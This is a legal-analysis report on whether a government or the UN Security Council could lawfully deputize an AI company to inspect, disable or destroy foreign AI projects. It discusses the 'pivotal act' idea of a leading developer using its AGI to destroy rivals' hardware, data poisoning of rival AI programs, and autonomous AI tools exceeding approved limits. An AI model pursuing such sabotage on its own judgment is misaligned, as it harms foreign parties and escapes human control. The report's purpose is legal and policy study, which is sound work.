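# Could a Government or the UN Security Council Authorize an AI Company to Act Against Foreign AI Projects?

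## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Some researchers and writers believe that a badly designed AGI could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. If they are right, one company building its own system carefully does not make the world safe, because a careless company could still build a dangerous one. A company that believes this and already has a very strong AI may want to stop other companies' projects. Some of those projects will be in foreign countries, where neither the company nor its government has authority.

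An AI company's own government, a group of governments acting together, or the United Nations (UN) Security Council, which has the main responsibility for international peace, might be able to authorize the company to act against foreign AI projects. To *deputize* a company is to give it public authority to do something it could not lawfully do on its own. The *mandate* is the document that grants this authority, whether a presidential order, a treaty decision or a Security Council resolution, and it has to be read together with its limits. An *AI project* is an organized effort to build an advanced AI system, including the staff, the computers and the training runs (the long computations in which a system learns from data).

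### Where the idea comes from

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped found the field of AI safety, makes a blunt case for stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. He argues that because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. In his view, if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the date. He concludes that the first developer must carry out a "pivotal act" while it has few or no rivals. By this he means a single, very large action that prevents other people from building an AGI that escapes human control and destroys the world.

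Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI. It is an illustration and not a plan. Yudkowsky calls it a mild overestimate of the power that the real deed would take, and argues that no weak and safe deed would do the job. (In the wider literature on AI safety a pivotal act can be anything that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Stopping all rivals is the version that raises a legal question.)

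In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch reports hearing the same reasoning from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom meant it seriously, and breaks it into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. The second is that if the first group to succeed lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, but would say that the world, not the first group, is letting the other projects continue. Critch argues that the conclusion does not follow, because a company with alarming new capabilities can show them to influential outsiders and win their help with regulation instead of doing everything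 itself.

Critch thinks humanity should have some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an irresponsible nation develops AGI unsafely, but that AI developers should not be the ones who plan to build that capability. A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts.

A mandate is an attempt to answer one objection, that no company has the right to shut down somebody else's laboratory. Under a mandate, a public body would decide on the action and the company would carry it out. The company would still have the capability, so a mandate cannot satisfy critics who object to that as much as to the company making the decision. That dispute is about *legitimacy*, the right to decide for others or their acceptance of that right. Most of what follows concerns legality, which is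 a separate matter.

### Company A and State X

An invented case will help to keep the law concrete. Company A is an American AI developer. It believes that a private laboratory in a foreign country, State X, is about to start a dangerous training run. It could do any of four things, in rising order of severity:

1. Refusal: Company A closes the laboratory's accounts and sells it nothing more.
2. Inspection: Company A secretly enters the laboratory's computer systems to find out what it is building.
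3. Disabling: Company A puts those systems out of action from a distance.
4. Destruction: Company A physically wrecks the laboratory's machines.

Refusing to supply a laboratory ordinarily needs no mandate, because a supplier may choose its customers within the limits of its contracts and competition law. The list includes refusal partly as a baseline and partly because it may fail, since the laboratory can buy from another supplier or use its own computers.

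Inspection does no damage, but a private person who secretly enters a foreign computer commits a crime in most countries. Disabling is harder to classify because the same act might idle some machines for an afternoon or ruin them permanently, and its legal description depends on the damage. If a government did what the fourth item describes on another country's soil without that country's consent, it would be hard to call the act anything but force.

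This report considers three versions of State X. It may be an ally of the United States, in which case the obvious first step is to ask its government to stop the run. It may be a treaty partner, meaning a state that has promised in advance to accept certain rules or inspections. Or it may be one of the five countries that can each veto Security Council action, which makes Council authorization least available in the hardest cases.

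Company A believes that the training run is dangerous, but no court or inspector has confirmed this, and Company A competes with the laboratory it wants to stop. The case involves one laboratory, one country and one training run, whereas the pivotal act Yudkowsky has in mind would affect every rival in the world, including several governments. A form of authority that cannot cover Company A's case is therefore very unlikely to cover a pivotal act.

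### Sovereignty and the three kinds of jurisdiction

A sovereign state governs its own territory and takes orders from no other state. The United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, makes the sovereign equality of all members its first principle. The classic statement about territory is older and comes from an arbitration between the Netherlands and the United States over the island of Palmas. The arbitrator, Max Huber, took each state's exclusive legal authority over its own territory as the starting point for most questions between nations.

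Lawyers divide *jurisdiction*, the reach of a state's authority, into three kinds. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make rules, adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to decide cases, and enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to make people comply. Here, enforcement jurisdiction covers any power to compel or to act, physically or digitally.

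The division matters because international law lets a state make rules and hold trials about foreign events if it has a sufficient connection to them, but strictly limits enforcement abroad. The leading authority is the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which France disputed Turkey's right to try a Frenchman after a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, split evenly, and their president decided the case with a casting vote. But Kamminga notes that nobody now contests the judgment's rule that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a custom or treaty specifically permits it.

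Suppose the US Congress made it a crime to conduct a training run that endangers Americans, wherever in the world it takes place. The United States could appeal to the "protective principle", an accepted ground for a state to legislate against foreign conduct that threatens its essential interests, although Kamminga warns that the conditions for using it are ill-defined. If the laboratory's director later travelled to New York, American officers could arrest them there, and an American court might hear the case. But the statute alone would not allow the United States to send officers into State X to switch the machines off.

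It also could not send them abroad just to inspect facilities, even if they damaged nothing. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, counts inspection as enforcement, together with arrests and the seizure of evidence. Inspecting over a network probably makes little legal difference. States have almost no official practice of letting their police break into computers abroad, and Ryngaert concludes that such intrusions are likely to fall under the same prohibition. He considers it unsettled whether the prohibition covers orders that compel an internet company to hand over data from foreign servers.

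Foreign enforcement that would otherwise violate a state's sovereignty does not do so if that state consents. Under treaties against drug and migrant smuggling, for example, some states have agreed to let foreign officers board their ships. States sometimes act without consent, and other governments object. After Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Nazi genocide, from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council adopted a resolution on the abduction.

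### Force and the Security Council

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter is stricter than the rules on jurisdiction. It prohibits UN member states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. *Use of force* here means violence or comparable damage. Conduct below that level can still be unlawful under the rule of *non-intervention*, which prohibits a state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide. Both rules apply to states, so a private company acting entirely on its own would be committing a crime under some country's domestic law but would not, in the ordinary sense, be violating Article 2(4). Once a government deputizes the company, the legal separation between company and state weakens or disappears.

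The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force, self-defense and action authorized by the Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A laboratory about to train a dangerous model has not attacked anyone, at least as most people use the words, so a government relying on Article 51 would have to argue otherwise.

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly, in which every Member State has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Substantive decisions need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council first determines that a situation threatens or breaches the peace, or that a state has committed aggression (Article 39). It may then order measures short of armed force, such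 as cutting economic relations or communications (Article 41), and if it considers those inadequate, it may take action by air, sea or land forces (Article 42). Article 41 mentions the telegraph and radio but not data centers, though its list consists of examples and the Council can order other measures. The Charter otherwise bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but expressly exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. This exemption is why the Council matters to anyone who wants to act inside State X against its government's will.

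The Council has no army. Article 43 provided for agreements by which members would place troops at its disposal, but states were unwilling to sign them. As a Council of Europe paper explains, the Council has instead authorized states to use force themselves, typically with the phrase "all necessary measures". *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent group Security Council Report, describes the Council's response to the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In April 1966 the Council allowed limited force to keep oil from reaching the territory through Mozambique, and in December it imposed a wide array of sanctions under Articles 39 and 41. Members must carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), and the Council may assign the work to all or some of them (Article 48). These articles refer to Members and do not mention companies.

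### Authorizing, delegating and hiring

People who propose to "deputize" an AI company tend to run together three relations that the law keeps apart.

A body *authorizes* an act when it makes lawful something that the actor could not otherwise lawfully do. The actor usually stays free to decline. For example, when the Security Council authorizes states to use all necessary measures, no state has to send troops.

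A body *delegates* when it hands over part of its own power to decide. If a group of governments left Company A to decide which foreign projects are dangerous, they would be delegating, and Company A would be choosing targets as well as acting against them. A body can delegate only powers it has, and the limits on those powers also bind the recipient.

*Hiring* a company gives it no public authority. If a government pays Company A to study the laboratory's published work, Company A may do only what it could have done without the contract.

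Real arrangements mix these. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a presidential memorandum from August 2026, combines hiring with authorizing. Vetted companies contract with the government to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups on its behalf and under its supervision. Combining the two is convenient for officials but makes the document harder to interpret later, because a company with a contract may think it also has permission to act, and a company with permission may come to think it can choose its targets.

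### The checks, in order

Someone judging a mandate for Company A can start with the permission that is easiest to obtain and consider the next one only if the first is not enough. This analysis ends almost immediately for refusal, but for destruction it has to cover every permission.

1. Can the American government permit the act under American law, and which officials have to approve it?
2. What is that permission worth in State X, whose government never agreed to it?
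3. If other governments join in, whom does their joint decision bind, and does it matter whether State X is among them?
4. Does the Security Council have the power to authorize a company, or only Member States, which might then use a company?
5. Would nine members vote for such a resolution, and would all five permanent members let it pass?
6. Do the words of the mandate reach this company, this laboratory and this act?
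7. If Company A disables the wrong machines, who answers for it? This turns largely on *attribution*, the rules that decide when a private party's conduct counts as the conduct of a state.
8. If the mandate is legally valid on every point, have the people whom it affects any reason to accept it?

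## What one government can authorize under its own law

The closest existing model for what Company A would need is the White House memorandum on hacking foreign criminal groups, which President Donald Trump signed on August 12, 2026. The fit is poor in places because the memorandum is meant to fight online fraud and extortion, not to stop AI laboratories. But its terms show how a government that wants to use private hackers tries to keep the arrangement lawful.

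### Why a company may not hack on its own

The main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which makes it a crime to enter a computer "without authorization" and a separate crime to damage one on purpose by sending it code. The Act protects practically every device connected to the internet, as Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay point out in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). It also covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce, so Company A would not be exempt just because the laboratory is abroad. A federal prosecutor's promise not to bring charges would not be enough, because victims can also sue and the promise would not bind the states, most of which have their own hacking laws.

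The Act has an exception, section 1030(f), for the "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement agency or an American intelligence agency. FBI agents with the proper authority can therefore break into a server without violating this statute. No court has decided whether the exception also covers a company doing the same work for the FBI. One argument for covering the company is that an operation officials plan, approve and supervise is the agency's activity, even if the company carries it out. An argument against is that Congress named agencies in the exception but not contractors. Cooper and colleagues, who are practicing lawyers, think a court would be unlikely to extend the exception to a company that acts without government direction. Anyone drafting a program for private hackers therefore has a strong reason to put officials in control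 of everything, which explains much of the August memorandum.

### From denial to memorandum

Some members of Congress have tried to change the statute. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves introduced a bill that would have given companies a defense against prosecution when they used certain measures against their attackers. Officials at the National Security Agency and the Justice Department were skeptical, and the bill did not pass. Other legislators have tried to revive the *letter of marque*, a government license that allowed private shipowners to capture enemy vessels and profit from the goods. The Constitution gives Congress the power to grant such letters. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed letting the president issue them against cybercriminals. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a similar bill under which licensed hackers would split their profits with the federal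 government (Hardy 2026, *Missed the Marque*).

The Trump administration took a different route, though for a while it denied doing so. In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) described a draft strategy for using private businesses against foreign hackers, to be followed by an executive order that might give the businesses more legal protection. The strategy released on March 6, 2026 promised companies "incentives" to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but did not authorize them to hack anyone.

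Later that month two officials tried to end the speculation. The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation* quotes Thomas Lind, a senior adviser in the Office of the National Cyber Director, who told a conference in Prague that bringing in the private sector did not mean letters of marque: "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates." The office's director, Sean Cairncross, said the same day in Washington that the administration wanted to know what companies could see of the attackers and was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns.

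Five months later the president signed the memorandum. Lind's denial narrowly holds up, because privateers chose which ships to chase and lived off the goods they captured, while the memorandum lets companies neither choose their targets nor take a share of what they seize. Cairncross's denial does not, because companies may now conduct offensive operations under contract.

### How the August program works

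The National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force on transnational crime, is responsible for the program. Two executive directors run it. The attorney general picks one from the Justice Department, and the secretary of homeland security picks the other from the Department of Homeland Security. To take part, a company must be private and American, pass a vetting of its staff, premises and track record, and sign a contract with one of the two departments, which will review its participation at least once a year.

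The departments may also demand a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it fails to comply with the contract. The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026) presented the penalty as certain, but the White House text only allows the departments to impose it. Hardy complains that the memorandum does not define non-compliance.

An operation starts with a lead, which the company may get from paying clients or from any federal, state, local, tribal or territorial agency. The company then proposes an operation to the center. Officials check that it will not conflict with the work of police, armed forces, diplomats or intelligence agencies. The directors review every proposal, consult each other, and give written approval and instructions before the company may act. They can approve surveillance, which means secretly entering a system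 to collect information, and "cyber effects", which means manipulating, disrupting or destroying computers, data or computer-controlled equipment.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If a company comes to believe an approved operation may have such results, it must notify the center immediately. If it finds that it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting an American's computer by mistake, it must stop, limit what it does with any data it collected, and notify the center, which notifies the Justice Department.

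The directors had 60 days, until about October 11, to write the operating procedures, and they can approve only operations that comply with those procedures. They must send the White House a status report within 180 days, by early February 2027, and another every year after that. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, noted after the signing that the memorandum on its own authorized no operation and that the government had not named any participating company. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in mid-October the administration was still finding people to lead the program and had not settled how to pay or protect companies.

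In November the same two departments announced a Threat Disruption Center within the same task force to combat online scams. Greig (2026), in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*, describes an older division of labor at the center. Companies pause payments, take down web domains or ban accounts under their own terms of service, while the police investigate and seize property with a court's approval.

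### The critics and the administration's answer

The main argument for the program is that the government lacks the capacity to respond to cybercrime. The White House says American consumers reported $20.8 billion in cyber-related losses in 2025. The FBI can pursue only the most important groups, and the military's hackers have other priorities.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told The Record that the administration should have worked with Congress to get the necessary authority instead of issuing a memorandum that "raises as many questions as it answers". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarizes a panel at which Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said of companies that "they're buying a lot of risk without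 much protection". He argued that a memorandum cannot override a statute, so this one creates no new authority. Companies are protected only while they follow their instructions without discretion, and the American government cannot shield them from foreign courts. They may even lose some legal protection, because some laws that let a service provider defend itself stop applying once the provider acts as the government's proxy.

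At the end of September, Cairncross defended the program by arguing that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime will benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). That may well be right, but whether section 1030(f) covers a participating company is a separate legal question. On that question, the administration has a better argument, which is that the program puts each operation under federal control so that the work counts as the government's own. This legal theory is reasonable but untested. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research center CSIS, recommends that Congress give participating companies blanket protection at first and decide after a year how much of it to keep.

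### Taking over domains with a court order

Companies had a lawful way to disrupt foreign criminals long before 2026. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sues the people behind a criminal network, often without knowing their names, and asks a judge to let it take over the network's web addresses or cut off its servers. Microsoft can then redirect the traffic so that infected computers no longer reach the people who control them. These suits apply old common-law rules on civil wrongs and property to digital systems, as Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) explain in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*. According to an older count in Lawfare, a website on national security law, Microsoft had brought 24 such cases since 2010 and seized more than 16,000 domains.

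The defendants may be anywhere in the world, but the orders work through intermediary businesses. In December 2023, a federal judge in New York issued an order against Storm-1152, a group that allegedly sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. The order went to three internet service providers (American Banker, *Court orders shutdown of websites said to target Microsoft, aid hackers*) and allowed Microsoft to seize infrastructure in the United States (National Law Review, *Kudos to Microsoft's Takedown of Storm-1152*, 2023). Microsoft needed a British court to act against RedVDS, a service for cybercriminals that ran on servers at a British host. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* called this the Digital Crimes Unit's first major legal action outside the United States.

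Company A could therefore use this route only if the laboratory depended on a business within the court's reach. If the laboratory rents its computers from an American cloud provider, a judge could order the provider to cut off its access. If it owns a data center in State X, a judge in New York has no authority over anyone who could turn the machines off, and losing a web address would not interrupt a training run.

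Company A would also need a legal claim. Microsoft sues over harm to itself and its customers. Company A would have grounds to sue if the laboratory had stolen its code or used its accounts fraudulently, but a competitor probably cannot sue over the danger of the laboratory's next model. An AI laboratory would also send lawyers to contest an order, which ransomware gangs rarely do.

### Does the laboratory fit the definition of a target?

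Suppose Company A joins the August program and proposes an operation against the laboratory. The program's targets are "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organizations", meaning foreign groups that conduct cyber-enabled crime against the American government, an American, or American interests. The White House text excludes groups that belong to a foreign state's apparatus or that a foreign state runs entirely.

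The laboratory is foreign, but it does not meet the crime requirement. No federal statute makes training a dangerous model an offense in itself, and building an AI system in one's own data center is not fraud, extortion or intrusion. However, the memorandum does not define "cyber-enabled crime", so the term might be read more broadly. When the Institute for Security and Technology panel considered whether the program could cover surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence American politics, Bailey could not rule it out.

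An official who wanted to authorize action against the laboratory might look for a related crime, such as the theft of *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from an American company. That argument would be reasonable if the theft had happened. But the approval would then be based on the theft, and if the operation's real purpose were to stop the training run on safety grounds, the theft would be a pretext. A laboratory that had committed no such crime would fall outside the definition, however dangerous its plans were.

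The memorandum's exclusion of foreign governments covers only groups that are part of a government or wholly directed by one, although CSIS reads it as forbidding action against state-associated groups. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A laboratory with state subsidies, state customers and one or two officials on its board would still count as private, but a national laboratory would be off limits. The program therefore could not be used against the projects most likely to have a state's full resources behind them.

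Many real projects would fall in between. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to separate from the government. CSIS warns that establishing such ties could take months of intelligence work, by which time the laboratory might have finished its training run.

With a corrected definition of a target, the rest of the memorandum would classify Company A's four options fairly well. Refusal needs no approval. Secret inspection matches the definition of a surveillance operation almost exactly. Disabling is a cyber effects operation. Destruction is too if Company A does it over a network, for instance by making the cooling system fail, but sending people to smash the machines falls outside the program.

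The ban on approving a use of force would then be the main limit. Idling the machines for an afternoon probably would not count as a use of force, but wrecking the whole data center probably would. The text of the ban covers only the two directors, and the president might claim some other authority for a harsher operation.

Company A's position as a competitor would cause more trouble. A Lawfare article that otherwise supports the memorandum calls its process for identifying targets "troublingly broad", because private companies and every level of government can nominate them. The published text has no rule for a company that nominates its own rival, presumably because companies rarely compete with targets such as ransomware gangs.

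Company A would probably also use its own AI for the operation. *License to Hack*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that autonomous tools make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits, and to do so at machine speed. A duty to stop on discovering a mistake gives less protection if the tool has taken a thousand further steps before anyone notices.

### What new law Company A would need

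The president could make some of the necessary changes alone. A second memorandum could add certain AI projects to the list of targets, lift the exclusion for state laboratories and send the hardest cases to more senior officials. The operation would still have to fall under an existing federal power, because section 1030(f) covers only "lawfully authorized" activity. Intelligence agencies would find such a power more easily than the police, who ordinarily need a crime to investigate.

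A memorandum cannot amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, cancel a victim's right to sue or repeal state hacking laws. Congress would have to pass a statute that does more than add the word "contractors" to section 1030(f). A usable statute would define forbidden projects by criteria an inspector can check, such as the amount of computing used or the absence of a required safety test. If it only prohibited "dangerous" projects, whoever applied it would decide which projects were forbidden. The statute would also have to name the official who decides whether a project qualifies, and require some evidence from a source other than the company that wants to act.

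The letter-of-marque bills would not authorize action against the laboratory. Schweikert's bill, as Cooper and colleagues quote it, goes further than the August memorandum because it would let the president commission private parties to seize the property of "any individual or foreign government". But the president would first have to find that the target is linked to a cybercrime enterprise responsible for an act of aggression against the United States, and the laboratory has no such link.

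Destruction also raises a constitutional question because Congress has the power to declare war, although presidents have often used limited force without seeking its approval. A statute that allowed Company A to destroy foreign data centers would come close to an authorization of military force, and legislators would presumably debate it as one.

The government could more simply inspect or disable a foreign project by doing the hacking itself. Section 1030(f) expressly names intelligence agencies, and the military's Cyber Command has a separate legal basis for its operations. Company A could supply tools and advice under contract, as CSIS notes private firms have long done. Officials would choose the target and carry out the operation, so Company A would need no public authority of its own. The government would still have a reason to deputize the company if only its staff and AI could do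 the job in time, but then the officials supervising it might struggle to judge what it was doing.

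## Why one government's authorization does not bind other countries

Suppose Congress passes the statute Company A needs and the president signs a mandate naming the laboratory. American prosecutors could no longer charge Company A's engineers with hacking the laboratory. Prosecutors in State X still could, because the computers are there and State X's criminal law applies. A judge in State X would have little reason to accept an American mandate as a defense, just as an American judge would not accept a foreign mandate from people who had broken into a data center in Virginia.

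If a company hacks under a US mandate, the United States may also be in breach of international law.

### What the *Lotus* judges decided

The collision behind the 1927 *Lotus* case killed eight Turkish sailors and passengers, and Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, an officer of the French ship. According to France, the Turkish court relied on an article of the penal code that covered crimes by foreigners against Turks abroad if the suspect was arrested in Turkey. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it.

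The full judgment, which WorldCourts publishes online, largely favored Turkey. The judges held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and courts to people and events abroad. But they also held that a state may not exercise its power on foreign soil "in any form" unless a rule of international law permits it.

Serdy (2026) separates the "*Lotus* principle", that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, from the narrower rule about who may try offenses after a collision at sea. The principle does not justify acts inside State X, because the judges in *Lotus* held that a state needs permission under international law to exercise its power in another state's territory. For those acts, Company A's lawyers therefore could not rely on the fact that no treaty specifically prohibits governments from disabling dangerous AI systems.

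A mandate would bring Company A under the same limit. In the French Ministry of Defense's *National position of France* (2019), France regards a cyberattack on French systems as a breach of sovereignty whether the attacker is a state agency, a body exercising governmental authority, or people acting on a state's instructions. On that view, a cyberattack on French systems by Company A on US instructions would breach French sovereignty just as one by the FBI would.

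Goldsmith and Loomis (2021), in *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*, argue that the ban on enforcement abroad covers only law enforcement, such as arrests, summonses and orders to hand over evidence, and that other rules govern espionage and military operations. If they are right, the legal basis that American officials choose at home affects whether the ban applies. If Congress banned dangerous training runs and Company A disabled the laboratory in State X to enforce that law, this would be law enforcement, which even Goldsmith and Loomis consider unlawful without State X's consent. If an intelligence agency instead directed the same act to protect national security, without applying any American statute to the laboratory, the ban on enforcement would not apply on their reading, though the rules on intervention and force still would. The August program falls under the ban even on this reading,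 because the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security run it to fight crime. The phrase "in any form" is a reason to doubt that the distinction is so sharp.

### Is secret entry unlawful in itself?

Goldsmith and Loomis were contributing to a larger dispute about whether a state breaks international law merely by entering a foreign computer without consent. The dispute concerns *customary international law*, the unwritten rules that form when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. For Company A, the answer determines whether a secret inspection that damages nothing is lawful between states. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments into three camps.

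France and the African Union take the strictest view. The African Union (2024), which has 55 member states, considers it unlawful for a state to gain "any unauthorized access" to computer infrastructure on foreign territory, however slight the harm. It argues that states differ so much in technical ability that, in practice, only the most powerful could make use of a rule tolerating small intrusions. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and extended it to industrial espionage. Kurosaki asks why a break-in at a chip manufacturer should count as a violation if a break-in at an AI training center does not.

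Most Western governments regard an intrusion as a violation only if it causes some harm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which independent experts hosted by a NATO-accredited center tried to restate the law on cyber operations, takes a similar position. The experts look for physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with functions that belong to government. In the lecture *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek 2024), the US State Department's then acting legal adviser surveyed the public statements of more than thirty states, many of which require the effects to be sufficiently serious. Canada, for example, weighs the scope and severity of the disruption.

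Britain accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it creates a separate rule against cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. Wright (2018) set out this position as attorney general in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*. Visek counts Britain as the only state to say this, and writes that the United States has avoided committing itself and is still studying the question. According to Kurosaki, both governments take these positions because they operate inside foreign networks and do not want a rule that would make this unlawful.

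None of the three views is settled law. Goldsmith and Loomis show that the Tallinn experts cited very little evidence of what states do, and that part of their rule depends on a passing remark in the Island of Palmas award. This criticism is weaker now than it was in 2021, because more than 100 states have published a position, individually or as a group, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. A new permanent UN forum may not settle the question, because it works by consensus and has inherited the old disagreements, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* explains.

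Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward the strict view even though many states hack each other. He relies on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which held that a breach does not undermine a rule if the state that commits it does not claim a right to act that way. Spies usually deny what they did, so the rule survives, but a published mandate openly claims a right. If the United States authorized Company A to inspect foreign laboratories on the theory that harmless entry breaks no rule, a foreign intelligence service could cite the same theory after copying Company A's model weights.

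Kurosaki points out that the US government describes American AI systems as vital to national security, yet has never committed to a rule that would make secretly stealing them unlawful.

For Company A, much depends on where the laboratory is. France would presumably call a secret inspection on its territory a breach, but Britain could not do so without contradicting its published view. Governments that see a breach only where there is harm would often have no complaint either. However, some of them also object when a foreign state usurps a governmental function, and checking whether an industrial site is safe is something governments do. An operation that resembles spying may therefore be easier to defend than one that resembles a regulator's visit.

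### When sabotage becomes intervention

Britain's position still gives foreign computers some protection through the rule of non-intervention. *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a later speech by a British attorney general (Braverman, 2022), quotes the Nicaragua judgment, under which a state's economic system and foreign policy are among the matters it may decide without coercion from others.

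Deciding whether to let a company train a large AI model looks like such a matter. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, issued by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2026, claimed for every country the right to choose its own path of AI development. If State X had promised by treaty to forbid training runs above a certain size, it would no longer be free to allow this one, and the rule would protect it less.

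Coercion is harder to establish. According to Visek, the Dutch government essentially defines it as compelling a state to do or not do something against its will. Braverman considers that too narrow and would include depriving a state of control over a matter it is entitled to decide. The African Union does not require an attempt at coercion to succeed.

Company A could reply that it coerced a laboratory, not the government of State X. Under the Dutch definition, this reply is fairly good if that government had no view about the training run. It is much weaker if the United States had asked State X to stop the run and State X had refused, because the sabotage would then override a government's decision. Asking first is still right, but a refusal would be evidence that later sabotage coerced State X.

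Braverman's examples of unlawful intervention include shutting down hospital computers and disrupting the systems behind lending and insurance. AI laboratories are not among her examples, but if the laboratory rents its machines from a data center that also serves hospitals and banks, Company A could accidentally commit one of the listed acts.

### When sabotage becomes force

Governments mostly judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its effects with those of ordinary weapons. Visek quotes the American view that an operation would likely qualify if it proximately causes death, injury or significant destruction. Costa Rica would also count the permanent disabling of systems that control critical infrastructure. France does not rule out calling an operation a use of force even if it has no physical effects, depending on factors such as whether a military body carried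 it out, how deep the intrusion went and what kind of system it hit.

Idling the laboratory's machines for an afternoon and wrecking them outright are the easy cases. A harder case between the two, which may tempt planners, is for Company A to corrupt the basic software inside the processors so that nobody could use them again. The machines would look undamaged, but the owner would have to replace them all. Costa Rica counts an operation that forces repairs or replacement as a possible breach of sovereignty, but it is unclear how many governments would call this one a use of force.

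The table applies each rule to Company A's four options, assuming the company acts under an American mandate and without State X's consent. Under the British view, only the last two columns matter.

| Act | Strict sovereignty rule (France, African Union) | Sovereignty rule that requires harm | Non-intervention | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No breach | No breach | No breach | No |
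| Inspection | Breach | Usually no breach, unless it usurps a governmental function | Usually no breach, because gathering information is not coercion | No |
| Disabling | Breach | Depends on severity; lasting loss of function is probably a breach | Breach if it takes the decision out of State X's hands | Unlikely if brief, possible if permanent |
| Destruction | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach | Very likely |

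The United States has some practice in disabling foreign targets. In 2018, US Cyber Command blocked internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that interfered in American elections. Goldsmith and Loomis describe this as the only acknowledged example of a strategy the United States considers lawful. The operation is a weak precedent for Company A because the target was already interfering in another country's affairs, whereas the laboratory is not.

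### Corn and Jensen's case for quiet sabotage

In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development, mainly through *data poisoning*, which means corrupting the data an AI system learns from. They conclude that careful operations of this kind could avoid breaking international law, but they do not recommend them.

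Corn and Jensen summarize their reasoning in *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a post on Articles of War, a blog about the law of war. States have long sabotaged each other in peacetime. In the early 1980s, for example, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that, in their account, led to a pipeline disaster. No rule makes sabotage or espionage unlawful as such, so an operation is unlawful only if it violates some other rule. Poisoned data is unlikely to cause damage comparable to that of an attack and is therefore probably not a use of force. Corn and Jensen consider unlawful intervention the more serious risk. In their view, it depends on the saboteur's intent, and an operation becomes coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative. They believe that some operations could slow a program without doing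 either.

This is persuasive as an account of what the rules on force permit. The wider conclusion requires an assumption about sovereignty, because under the African Union's position a saboteur who enters Chinese computers to alter data has already broken the law. A saboteur might avoid that objection by poisoning public data instead. Many developers collect training data from the public internet, and Kurosaki mentions research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major datasets for as little as $60. But the poisoned data would also reach other developers who collect it, possibly including Company A.

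The point about intention is a bigger problem for a mandate. Corn and Jensen consider a limited operation that slows a rival down, and officials could keep its purpose vague. Company A wants the laboratory to stop. A mandate that an auditor or a court could use would have to state this purpose, and would therefore supply evidence of coercion that might be missing if the operation were secret.

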